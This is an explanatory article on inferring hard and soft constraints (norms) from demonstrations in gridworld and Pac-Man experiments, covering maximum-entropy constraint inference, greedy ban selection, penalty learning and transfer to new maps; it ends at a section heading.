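# Gridworld and Pac-Man experiments on separating norms from task rewards

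## What does it mean to separate a norm from a task reward?

An agent's behaviour usually depends on both the task it is trying to do and the rules it follows while doing it. Separating a norm from a task reward means working out, from a record of the agent's behaviour, how much of it each one explains. Some machine-learning research studies this problem in very small simulated worlds, mainly gridworlds (boards of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time) and versions of the maze game Pac-Man.

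An agent on such a board may walk around a cell it could have crossed, and an observer who sees only the path can't tell why. A rule may forbid the cell. The agent may dislike the cell but be willing to cross it for a good enough reason. Or crossing may have gained the agent nothing, in which case the path carries no information about the cell. These explanations lead to different behavior once the agent has a different task.

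### Decision processes and demonstrations

Researchers usually describe a world of this kind as a Markov decision process. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, list its five parts. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. On a plain grid, the state is the cell the agent occupies; in Pac-Man, it also includes where the ghosts are and which dots remain. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each move, and a discount factor shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to collect as much discounted reward as it can.

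A policy specifies the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, which the papers call a trajectory. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from an agent that the learner assumes is following the norm.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward that the agent was pursuing. The answer is never unique. Scobee and Sastry (2019) give a trivial example in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), there are infinitely many candidate rewards.

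Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among the candidates, and it has become the common basis for work on inferring constraints, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In a world where every action has a certain outcome, the model is

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\text{path})}$$

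where $R$ is the total reward of the path and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all available paths, so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes a "noisily optimal" agent, one that mostly takes good paths, takes worse ones exponentially less often the worse they are, and has no favourite among paths of equal reward.

If the shortcut through the cell is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and there are no other routes, the shortcut is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the detour, so the agent takes it 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises this to 88%, although the agent's preferences have not changed in the ordinary sense. The scale of the reward therefore also reflects how consistently the agent chooses the better route. Scobee and Sastry first write this consistency as a separate parameter, then drop it by assuming that the designer's reward already has the right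 scale. Where actions have random outcomes, the formula needs an extra factor for the probabilities of those outcomes and becomes an approximation.

A rule removes paths from the formula. If it removes the shortcut, $Z$ shrinks and the probability of the detour rises from 27% to 100%. A learner can infer a forbidden cell from changes like this.

### Bans and penalties

Scobee and Sastry define a hard constraint as a set $C$ of state-action pairs that may never occur, whatever the reward. They impose it by removing the forbidden actions from those available in each state. The set can cover a state, an action, or a feature, which is a property that the designer lets the learner refer to, such as the colour of a cell or "a ghost was eaten". The choice of features matters because a learner can only express a rule in terms of the features it has. A rule like "keep off blue cells" still has a meaning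 on a different map, even if it is wrong there, while "keep off the cell in row 3, column 4" is useless.

A soft constraint is a price. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, write it as a subtraction:

$$R^{C} = R^{N} - R^{R}$$

Here $R^{N}$ is the nominal reward, meaning the task reward the learner knows before any norm is introduced, and $R^{R}$ is a non-negative penalty for breaking the rule. The motivating example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. If the shortcut through the forbidden cell is worth 10 and the detour is worth 9, any penalty above 1 makes a perfect optimiser take the detour, but a large enough reward on the far side makes it cross the cell again.

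The word "soft" has another meaning in this literature. Liu and colleagues call a constraint soft when it caps expected cost, so the agent may incur a high cost on some paths as long as the average stays under a threshold. The constraint becomes hard when the threshold is lowered to the smallest possible cost, usually zero. An agent that stays under the threshold receives no penalty, whereas Glazier and colleagues study a penalty that applies to every violation.

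A hard constraint is not necessarily a norm. Scobee and Sastry's example of their set $C$ includes both a car's legal speed limit of 100 km/h and its engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s². A learner that sees only good demonstrations cannot distinguish a wall from a rule, because the demonstrators cross neither. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions and distinct from both physical limits and the task. In their simulated communities, an agent can always make the forbidden move, but it gets caught.

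Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, also treat a norm as a yes-or-no classification and keep the reward function for an agent's individual desires. Their classifier takes in the agent's whole history because some norms are obligations, which a list of forbidden cells can't express. For example, an agent in the cleaner's role that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

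### What the designer tells the learner

The experiments differ above all in what the learner gets for free.

In the most common design for inferring constraints, the learner is given demonstrations and a nominal task reward, such as "reach the goal quickly", and has to find the norm. It looks for a rule that explains why the demonstrators' behaviour differs from what that reward alone would produce. The nominal reward may be a generic guess at the task or, as Scobee and Sastry suggest, something learned by IRL from behaviour recorded before the rule was in force. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers fix the reward because many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward leaves fewer to consider.

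An observer who knows the reward can rule out one of the three explanations. If crossing the cell would have earned one more point, the cell was not useless, and the detour needs another reason. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe the idea as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also assume the reward is known in their main setting. They learn a model of how the world responds to actions, use it to generate higher-reward variations on the demonstrations, and treat these as made-up examples of rule-breaking.

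The task reward alone does not determine which prohibitions an agent is following. Liu and colleagues draw a single path alongside three different forbidden regions, each consistent with it. Only one of the regions would explain the agent's detour. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the detour.

Noothigattu and colleagues use a variant in which the agent learns the task reward by playing Pac-Man for points and learns the rule against eating ghosts only from demonstrations.

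If the learner knows neither the reward nor the norm, it needs demonstrations from agents with different tasks. A single agent's detour might reflect only its own preferences. When agents with quite different tasks all avoid the same cell, even though doing so lowers each one's task reward, a shared rule becomes the more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that demonstrators have different unknown rewards but the same unknown constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) also mixes the demonstrations together, so the learner must work out which paths came from agents with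 the same preferences. Varying the tasks is not always enough, because if every demonstrator dislikes mud, their paths will look much as they would if mud were illegal.

A designer can also write the norm down instead of having the agent infer it, so the agent only has to comply while doing its task. Glazier and colleagues object that this requires an expert who knows both the domain and the rules, which is the work that learning from demonstrations was supposed to avoid. The design is still useful as an experimental control. Li and colleagues give one of their language models the rule it would otherwise have to discover, which helps them tell whether a model fails because it doesn't know the rule or because it can't follow it.

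Finally, the norm may be hidden while violations of it are visible. Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a community where anyone who breaks the rule is marked with a visible red X for one time step. This gives the newcomer labelled examples of the forbidden act, which law-abiding demonstrators cannot provide. The set-up also combines the two kinds of constraint. The community judges each move as either allowed or forbidden, but the newcomer's reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty whenever it is sanctioned.

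### Why the worlds are small, and what counts as success

The main advantage of a small world is that the designer put the forbidden cells there and can therefore check whether the learner's answer is right. Ziebart and colleagues, by contrast, built the maximum-entropy model for the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They could check predicted routes against real ones, but had no way to look up what the drivers truly cared about.

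Small worlds also make exact calculation possible. Four possible moves over 20 steps give more than a trillion sequences, which would be impractical to list. A recursion that works backwards from the last step can sum over all of them without listing any, and on a small board it takes little enough computation to repeat for many candidate rules. Even a six-by-six board, however, has $2^{36}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, about 69 billion, and a great many of them will be compatible with any handful of paths.

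Success in these experiments can mean several things. Rule recovery means the inferred rule forbids the same things as the true one. Behavioural match means the learner acts as the demonstrators did in the world where it learned, whatever rule it has inferred. Transfer means the learner still follows the true rule in a new layout or with a new goal.

Glazier and colleagues measure the first two separately, as does the related paper *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). For the rule, they count false positives, which are constraints that the learner reports but the designer never imposed. For behaviour, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. A learner that forbids nothing has no false positives, so a score for the rule also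 has to count the prohibitions the learner missed.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a learner matches the demonstrators' behaviour without recovering their rule. The rule bans entering a cell on the shortcut. The shortcut is worth 10 and the detour 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. The learner concludes that the cell carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. This lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5, so the learner also takes the detour every time, even though it does not treat the cell as forbidden. If the job changes so that the detour is worth only 8, the learner will cross the cell, while an agent with the ban will still take the detour.

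With a heavier penalty, the agent would still choose to cross, but only if the detour were worse. With a penalty of 10, a noisily optimal agent in the original world would cross about once in 8,000 trips, and no realistic set of demonstrations could distinguish that from a ban.

The opposite mistake is to forbid too much. Kim and colleagues warn that constraint learning tends to ban everything the expert did not do. An agent with such a rule never breaks the true norm on the board where it learned, so it would pass any test there that counted only violations, even if it could no longer reach a new goal. Li and colleagues therefore count an episode as a joint success only if the agent finishes its whole task without any violations, and they test it both on the layout where it learned the norm and on one it has never seen.

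## How can a forbidden cell be inferred from the paths an agent takes?

Scobee and Sastry proposed a way to infer bans without assuming that everything the demonstrators never did is forbidden. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The method suits worlds small enough for a computer to keep a table of every state and action, and most later work on such worlds extends it or responds to it.

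### Removing the paths nobody took

The learner starts with a nominal world, which has the map, the possible moves and the nominal reward but no bans. It calculates how often a noisily optimal agent would take each path in that world, then looks for bans that would make the demonstrated paths more likely.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of $N$ independent demonstrations, given a set of bans $C$, is

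$$P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\text{path}_i)}$$

as long as none of the demonstrations breaks a ban. If one does, the probability is zero. The rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so the learner can only change $Z(C)$, the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the paths that are still allowed. To make the demonstrations as probable as possible, it has to make $Z(C)$ as small as possible without removing a path that somebody took. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the largest share of the paths the learner expected to see, and none of the paths it did see.

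A ban on an unvisited cell explains much of the agent's path if the cell is in the middle of the obvious route, but almost nothing if it is in a far corner.

However, each extra ban on a state-action pair missing from the demonstrations either shrinks $Z(C)$ or leaves it unchanged. Scobee and Sastry assume that all sets of bans are equally plausible beforehand, so the formula gives no advantage to a short list. A learner free to choose any set will therefore always do best by forbidding every such pair.

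They discuss three solutions. A designer can restrict the learner to a library of plausible rules, which takes knowledge of the domain. The learner can apply a penalty for each ban, but then it has to compare every combination of bans, and the number of combinations doubles with each new candidate. They choose the third, a greedy search that adds one ban at a time and stops early. Each candidate is a single cell, a single action (such as "move up-left") or a single feature (such as "blue cell"). On a 9-by-9 board with eight moves and a couple of coloured features, this means comparing about 90 candidates per round instead of some $10^{27}$ combinations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still describes the full search as intractable and greedy search as the way to avoid it.

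To compare the candidates, the learner computes the share of expected paths that touch each one at least once. The older algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues counts total visits, so a path that crosses the same cell three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry modify it to count each path only once per candidate. One pass backwards through time gives the probabilities of the agent's moves in every cell, and one pass forwards gives the share of paths that have touched each cell, action or feature. The learner bans the candidate with the largest share, recalculates the shares, and repeats. If a ban leaves a cell without a legal move, the learner also bans the moves that lead into that cell.

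Picking the best ban each time does not always produce the best set. Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss by treating the task as a maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible. After $i$ rounds, the greedy choice has removed at least

$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the path probability that the best possible set of $i$ bans would have removed. That is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below about 63%. The guarantee is about how much unobserved behaviour the bans remove. A greedy set could meet it comfortably and still consist of the wrong cells.

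### When to stop

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the paths in the demonstrations and the paths that the learner's current model predicts. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the observed distribution and $Q$ the predicted one. If the best remaining ban would lower the divergence by no more than a set threshold, the learner discards it and stops. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 for their main results.

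Suppose a ban removes paths with total probability $p$ under the current model. Every remaining path becomes more probable by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so the divergence falls by exactly $-\ln(1-p)$. The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to $p \approx 0.095$, so the learner bans an unvisited cell if the model gave more than about a 9.5% probability to paths crossing it. The number of demonstrations matters only because each new demonstration may visit a cell and so remove it from the candidates.

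A world with three routes shows what follows. The short route costs 2, the middle route costs 3 and the long route costs 4, and all ten demonstrations take the middle one. Since reward is minus cost, the middle route's probability in the nominal world is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.245$$

It would be very unlikely for all ten agents to choose it. The learner first bans the short route, which it expected 67% of agents to take, and the probability of the middle route rises to 0.731. So far, this is the desired behavior. The table shows the calculation for this world and for another in which the long route costs 7.

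| Banned so far | Middle route, if long costs 4 | Divergence | Middle route, if long costs 7 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 1.408 | 0.268 | 1.318 |
| Short route | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Short and long routes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the long route at 4, a second ban lowers the divergence by another 0.313. This is well above the threshold of 0.1, so the learner forbids the long route too, whether or not the true rule does. At the start, banning the long route would have lowered the divergence by only 0.094, just under the threshold. The correct ban on the short route increases the effect of banning the long one, because agents in the model who would have taken the short route now have to go somewhere else.

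Whether the second ban is a mistake depends on the number of demonstrations. If the long route were allowed, 73% of agents would still take the middle route, so a single demonstration is almost no evidence of a ban. Ten agents in a row would all avoid the long route about 4% of the time, so ten demonstrations are decent evidence. The test doesn't account for the number of demonstrations, so the learner forbids the long route in both cases.

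With the long route at 7, the second ban would lower the divergence by only 0.018, so the learner stops without adding it. If the long route is forbidden, the learner misses the prohibition. It would still miss it after a thousand demonstrations, even though the probability that nobody would take the route if it were allowed is by then below one in ten million.

### A grid with known answers

Scobee and Sastry's main test was a 9-by-9 grid. The agent started in the bottom-left corner, had to reach the bottom-right corner, and could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Its reward was minus the distance travelled. Some cells produced a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true world contained forbidden states, actions and features, and the learner received 100 demonstrations sampled from an agent that avoided them all.

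In its first three rounds, the learner selected a feature, then an action, then a state, and all three were real constraints. The learner compares "never touch this colour", "never make this move" and "never enter this cell" on the same scale, so the designer does not have to say beforehand what kind of rule to look for.

The learner never found the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent going from the left edge to the right edge has almost no reason to make that move, so its absence from the observed paths was little evidence of a ban. The omission is harmless for that task, but it matters if the agent next has to go from the bottom-right corner to the top-left. The forbidden diagonal is the ideal move for that trip, and a learner with the incomplete rule would try to make it eight times in a row.

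Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten random draws for each setting. They measured false positives as the proportion of selected constraints that were not in the true world. Lowering the threshold or using fewer demonstrations produced more false positives. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner could match the observed paths very closely while selecting many false constraints. A learner can therefore match behaviour closely but recover the rules poorly, even when the designer has supplied the correct reward.

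The same algebra explains both trends. If an allowed cell sits exactly at a threshold $d$ and the model is otherwise correct, the chance that $N$ demonstrations all miss the cell is $e^{-dN}$. At a threshold of 0.1, that chance is 37% with 10 demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 with 100. At a threshold of 0.01, it is still 37% with 100 demonstrations. A cautious designer could use this formula to choose a threshold that suits the amount of data. Scobee and Sastry instead chose 0.1 because it gave a good balance on this grid, where they knew the right answers.

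More demonstrations keep the learner from wrongly forbidding a permitted cell only if the model is otherwise correct, meaning that agents cross the cell as often as the nominal reward implies. If the demonstrators avoid the cell for reasons the designer left out of that reward, the learner will still forbid it, however many demonstrations it sees.

### People walking round an obstacle

The other experiment used people, so the learner could not be given their true reward. Sixteen volunteers walked across a floor to a fixed goal with an obstacle in the way. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each walk into a path on that grid. They estimated the nominal reward by running maximum-entropy IRL on walks that people had made without the obstacle. The learner could then account for the change only by marking cells as forbidden.

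The learner found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells outside it. It missed cells because of its stopping rule. Once it had banned part of the obstacle, few expected paths still crossed the rest, so it stopped. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, could also have produced more spurious cells.

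This is a reasonable result for a real dataset, but the test conditions were favourable. The learner had "before" and "after" recordings of the same task, and it had to find a solid object directly across the natural route. For most norms there is no "before" recording. The demonstrators also could not walk through the obstacle, so the test is closer to detecting a physical barrier than to inferring a rule that people could choose to break.

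### Worlds where moves can go wrong

On a slippery floor, an agent's actions don't fully determine its path, so a learner that scores whole paths can mistake luck for planning. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces the path formula with maximum causal entropy, a model in which the agent's choice at each step can depend only on what has already happened.

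Random moves also make it harder to define a forbidden cell, since an agent may enter one while trying to avoid it. McPherson and colleagues use a chance constraint, which allows an action if its probability of landing in the forbidden cell is below a limit $\psi$. In their gridworld, each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions, chosen at random, and $\psi$ was 0.25. The constraint therefore allowed an agent to walk past a forbidden cell, with about a 1.4% risk of entering it at each step, but not to move into it deliberately.

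In principle the learner can also infer the limit $\psi$, and so recover how much risk the demonstrators accept. Inference would again favour strictness, because the likelihood is always highest at the lowest $\psi$ that no demonstration contradicts. The experiment did not test this, because it used the same known limit for every cell.

With 100 noisily optimal demonstrations, McPherson and colleagues report that the learner had recovered the true constraints by its fifth pick. For its sixth, it wrongly chose a cell on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, and it did not find real constraints further out. The gains had already dropped off after the fourth pick, so a stopping rule would have needed a threshold within a narrow range to accept the fifth pick and reject the sixth.

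### The same errors in 2026

Shah and colleagues use the same greedy search in a harder setting, where the learner must also infer the demonstrators' preferences. Their 6-by-6 grid had two kinds of demonstrator, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and both were forbidden to enter water. From 20 unlabelled paths, the learner correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several dry tiles that no demonstrator had visited, including one near the top right.

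On average over 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05, 86.9% of the tiles the learner forbade were truly forbidden (its precision), and it found 95.5% of the truly forbidden tiles (its recall). Shah and colleagues also report a false positive rate of about 2% for the same runs. That figure makes sense only as the share of permitted tiles that were wrongly forbidden, and most maps have many more permitted tiles than forbidden ones. Scobee and Sastry instead divide the wrong bans by all the bans, which would give about 13% here.

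Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2.0 on a 5-by-5 grid and found the fewest false positives at 2.0. By the calculation above, a learner with that threshold marks a tile as forbidden only if it predicted that roughly 86% of paths would cross it. Such a learner will rarely mark any tile, so its low false positive rate is weak evidence that 2.0 is a good threshold. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 20, the false positive rate rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells, as expected when the same number of paths covers a smaller share of the grid.

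They also compared their learner with the method of McPherson and colleagues on a 5-by-5 grid. The mean squared error of the recovered constraints was 0.027 for the new learner and 0.25 for the older method. If forbidden tiles count as 1 and allowed tiles as 0, these errors are equivalent to less than one wrong tile for the new learner and about six for the older method. The new learner's ability to tell the grass-lovers from the rock-lovers can't explain much of this improvement. In a separate test over 50 runs, the full version had an error of 0.0233, and a version that treated all the walkers as one group had an error of 0.0267.

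### Guarantees, and rules that leave no trace

None of these experiments shows how much data is enough. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives an answer for a different goal. Its learner aims to recover the whole set of minimal rules that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, rather than a single rule.

They sort every action in every state by comparing it with what the expert does. If the expert takes the action, it is allowed. If the expert never takes it and it would have earned more reward, it must break the rule, since otherwise the expert would have been missing out. If the expert never takes it and it would have earned no more, there is no reason to ban it. (Their informal explanation treats an equally good path that the expert avoids as a violation, but the formal definition does not.)

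In the three-route world, this learner would infer a ban on the short route but not on the long one, whether the long route's cost was 4 or 7. That removes the false positive, but the learner could never discover a real ban on the long route, however many demonstrations it saw. The results differ from Scobee and Sastry's because their method assumes a noisily optimal expert, who would sometimes take a worse route if it were allowed, so the absence of that route from the demonstrations is evidence of a ban. It is not evidence if the expert is assumed to be a perfect optimiser, who would never take a worse route anyway.

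Yue and colleagues give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With a chosen high probability, every rule in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set and vice versa, meaning that the two rules assign nearly the same expected cost to the relevant behaviour. The number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times the data. The bound also gets worse when a forbidden action would have gained the expert very little, because the learner then has to measure a small advantage precisely. Even with unlimited data, the learner could only recover the exact set of compatible rules and could not tell which of them is the true one.

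The later experiments used four gridworlds in which 5% of moves were random. In two of them, the overlap between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below a perfect score. The forbidden cells that the learner missed made no difference to the expert's best behaviour, just like the up-left diagonal in the older experiment. Five years of better theory had not made such rules detectable, and on this evidence it can't, because the expert's behaviour contains no information about them.

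### Taking the ban to a new map

A penalty would produce the same paths as a ban, so it is unclear why a learner should infer a ban instead. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a learner that inferred an explicit constraint with one that inferred a correction to the reward, just large enough to make the expert's behaviour optimal.

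The correction was easier to learn than the explicit constraint. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the explicit constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true gap may be smaller because these are only upper bounds, but the correction also converged faster in the experiments.

Each of their four gridworlds also had a second version, in which 10% of moves were random instead of 5% and the goal reward rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the gridworld. In these versions, the learned corrections led to policies that broke the rule, while the explicit constraints did not. The experiment shows the same failure as Liu and colleagues' example of a shortcut whose penalty is too small. The test was hard on the corrections, because raising the goal reward is about the most direct way to outweigh a penalty.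 But it is relevant in practice, because a designer who transfers a rule to a new task often can't know what the reward there will be.

Yue and colleagues prove the safety guarantee for explicit constraints only when the constraints are hard and the forbidden actions would have been advantageous in both the old world and the new one. The guarantee doesn't cover the up-left diagonal. They note that a learner could also satisfy it by blocking everything the expert didn't do, so they prove a separate result about reaching the goal well in the new world, which requires actions to have similar effects in both worlds.

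*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, a 2025 paper, points to a further difficulty in its title. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure. If a strip of ice always carries the agent into a forbidden cell, sensible demonstrators avoid both the ice and the cell, and a learner may conclude that both are forbidden. This does no harm on the original map, but if the next agent has boots that grip, the ban on the ice is unnecessary and may block the only route. The problem doesn't show up in most gridworlds because an agent can nearly always stop or turn round before reaching the forbidden cell.

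### Choosing where to watch

If some rules leave no trace in the available paths, researchers can collect different paths. In their 2024 work on exploration, Yue, Li and Liu let the learner move around the grid and observe what the expert would do in each state it reaches. This helps the learner much more than recorded paths do, because it also shows what the expert would do in places the expert would never visit.

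They propose two ways to use it. One sends the learner wherever its estimate of the rule has the largest possible error. The other ignores uncertainty that could not matter and restricts the learner to behaviour that might still be optimal. They compared both with four standard exploration strategies, including random movement. The restricted strategy needed the fewest samples and reached about the same final performance as the others. In a real setting, though, someone would have to accept that the learner explores before it knows what is forbidden.

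A learner can choose better questions if it tracks its uncertainty, which a single list of forbidden cells doesn't record. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead developed a method that gives a probability for each possible set of constraints. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation on the same method, lists active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data, among the uses of these probabilities. The method can also work with partial paths and imperfect demonstrators.

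The three routes show what probabilities add to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the short route is already known to be forbidden, and the learner starts with a 50% probability that the long one is too. If the long route has a cost of 4, that probability rises to 58% after one demonstration of the middle route and 96% after ten. If it has a cost of 7, ten demonstrations raise the probability only to 55%. Scobee and Sastry's learner labels the long route "forbidden" in the first two cases and "allowed" in the last. The Bayesian learner would report the last case as uncertain and could request a demonstration of a task in which the long route would be worth taking.

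*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) extends this idea from tables to spaces where position varies continuously. Its algorithm samples several plausible versions of the unknown constraint from a statistical model and uses them to generate new demonstrations that should be informative.

On the 9-by-9 grid, a single demonstration from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would show, without statistics, whether the agent may move diagonally up and left. The original 100 demonstrations could not show this. The trip takes at least eight steps if the move is allowed and sixteen if it is not. To request this demonstration, though, the designer would have to suspect a rule about the diagonal move, or at least think of trying a different start and goal.

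## What changes when the rule has a price or the demonstrators err?

Scobee and Sastry's greedy learner can only ban something that no demonstrator did. If one demonstrator in a hundred enters a forbidden cell, banning that cell gives the full set of demonstrations a probability of zero, so the learner has to discard the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs every demonstration to be free of violations, and they suggest relaxing this requirement for data that nobody has sorted into successes and failures.

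This condition is hard to meet. If each demonstrator breaks the rule 1% of the time, a set of 100 demonstrations has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. A single violation rules out the ban, and without the ban the learner's model doesn't fit the rest of the data. For example, if the route through the forbidden cell has a total reward of −2 and the detour has −3, the learner predicts that 73% of agents will cross the cell, when only one in a hundred did.

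McPherson and colleagues' extension to slippery floors solves part of the problem. Under its chance constraints, an agent that walks past the cell and slips into it has broken no rule. But when the learner must also infer how much risk the rule allows, it uses the highest risk that any demonstrator accepted. On their grid, an agent that deliberately steps into the cell has a 90% chance of landing there. One such step by a demonstrator raises the limit to 90%, and since no move on that grid is riskier, the ban no longer excludes any move.

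### Replacing bans with penalties

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs* (2021) introduced MESC-IRL (maximum entropy inverse soft-constraint IRL), in which the agent's reward is the nominal reward minus a learned penalty, called the residual. A path through a penalised cell becomes less likely but stays possible, so a few violations in the demonstrations reduce the estimated penalty without removing the rule.

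The penalty is a weighted sum of features. A 9-by-9 grid has 92 of them: one for each of the 81 cells, one for each of the eight moves, and three for the colours (blue, green and none). The learner adjusts the penalty $\omega_k$ on feature $k$ by following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi_k]$$

where $\phi_k$ is the number of times a path triggers the feature. If agents in the model enter blue cells twice per trip and the demonstrators enter them once, the learner raises the penalty on blue. It stops when the two averages agree. The model uses maximum causal entropy, so it can allow for random moves.

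The features overlap, so it can be ambiguous which one carries a penalty. A penalty of 50 on the colour blue has the same effect as a penalty of 50 on the location of each blue cell, as long as the blue cells stay in the same places.

### How accurate were the penalties?

In the experiments, the penalty was 4 for a straight move, about 5.7 for a diagonal move, and 50 for each violation. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. Some tests, including the comparison with Scobee and Sastry, had no random moves. In the others, 10% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction.

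With these numbers, the constraints are much less soft than they sound. A penalty of 50 outweighs twelve straight moves, and few detours on a 9-by-9 board are that long. A noisily optimal agent that could avoid a violation with two extra moves would choose the violation less than once in a quadrillion trips. Almost all the violations in the demonstrations must therefore have come from failed moves. The experiments show that the method can cope with failed moves, but they provide little evidence on whether it can measure a penalty that agents sometimes choose to incur.

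The scoring doesn't test the size of the penalty directly either. The learner converts each penalty $R^R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R^R-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. The score $\zeta$ is a rescaled penalty. The paper calls it the probability that something is forbidden, but a cell with no penalty still scores 27%.

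To compare MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's greedy learner, the team used the older method's grid, with hard constraints and no random moves. They counted a penalty as a ban if $\zeta$ was at least 0.6. MESC-IRL did better than the greedy learner when there were few demonstrations and about equally well when there were more. A cutoff of 0.7 produced fewer false bans but matched the demonstrators' behaviour less well, because it missed too many real bans. As with the greedy learner's threshold, the team could choose the cutoff using a grid whose true constraints they knew.

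The tests of soft constraints used random maps with six blue cells, six green cells and six individually penalised cells. Glazier and colleagues counted a false positive only if $\zeta$ exceeded its true value by more than a set margin. False positives fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, and they report that with a margin of 0.2 the learner almost never invented a constraint. They chose 0.2 because it gave the fewest false positives, but widening the margin can never increase that count, so this criterion always favours a more lenient margin.

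The 2021 paper also counted missed constraints and found few. The follow-up drops this measure, on the grounds that demonstrations contain no information about cells nobody has a reason to approach. That's a fair defence of the learner, but a missed constraint can still matter on the next task, as with the up-left diagonal on Scobee and Sastry's grid.

### Taking the penalties to a new grid

Glazier and colleagues also tested whether penalties learned on one map help on another. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the individually penalised cells. On the new map they collected 50 more demonstrations and ran the learner twice, once starting from the old penalties and once from scratch. Over 50 repetitions, the learner converged faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrators more closely when it started from the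 old penalties.

This is evidence of a useful head start, but it doesn't show that an agent would follow the rule on a new map without further help, because both learners saw the new demonstrators' behaviour. The comparison was also uneven, since one learner had information from 100 demonstrations and the other from 50.

Glazier and colleagues describe being able to transfer constraints as an advantage over the Pac-Man system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which switches between two policies and has no separate constraints to transfer. However, Glazier and colleagues changed the layout without making violations more profitable. When Yue and colleagues raised the goal reward in their 2025 gridworlds, agents with learned reward corrections broke the rule.

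### A psychological model of the trade-off

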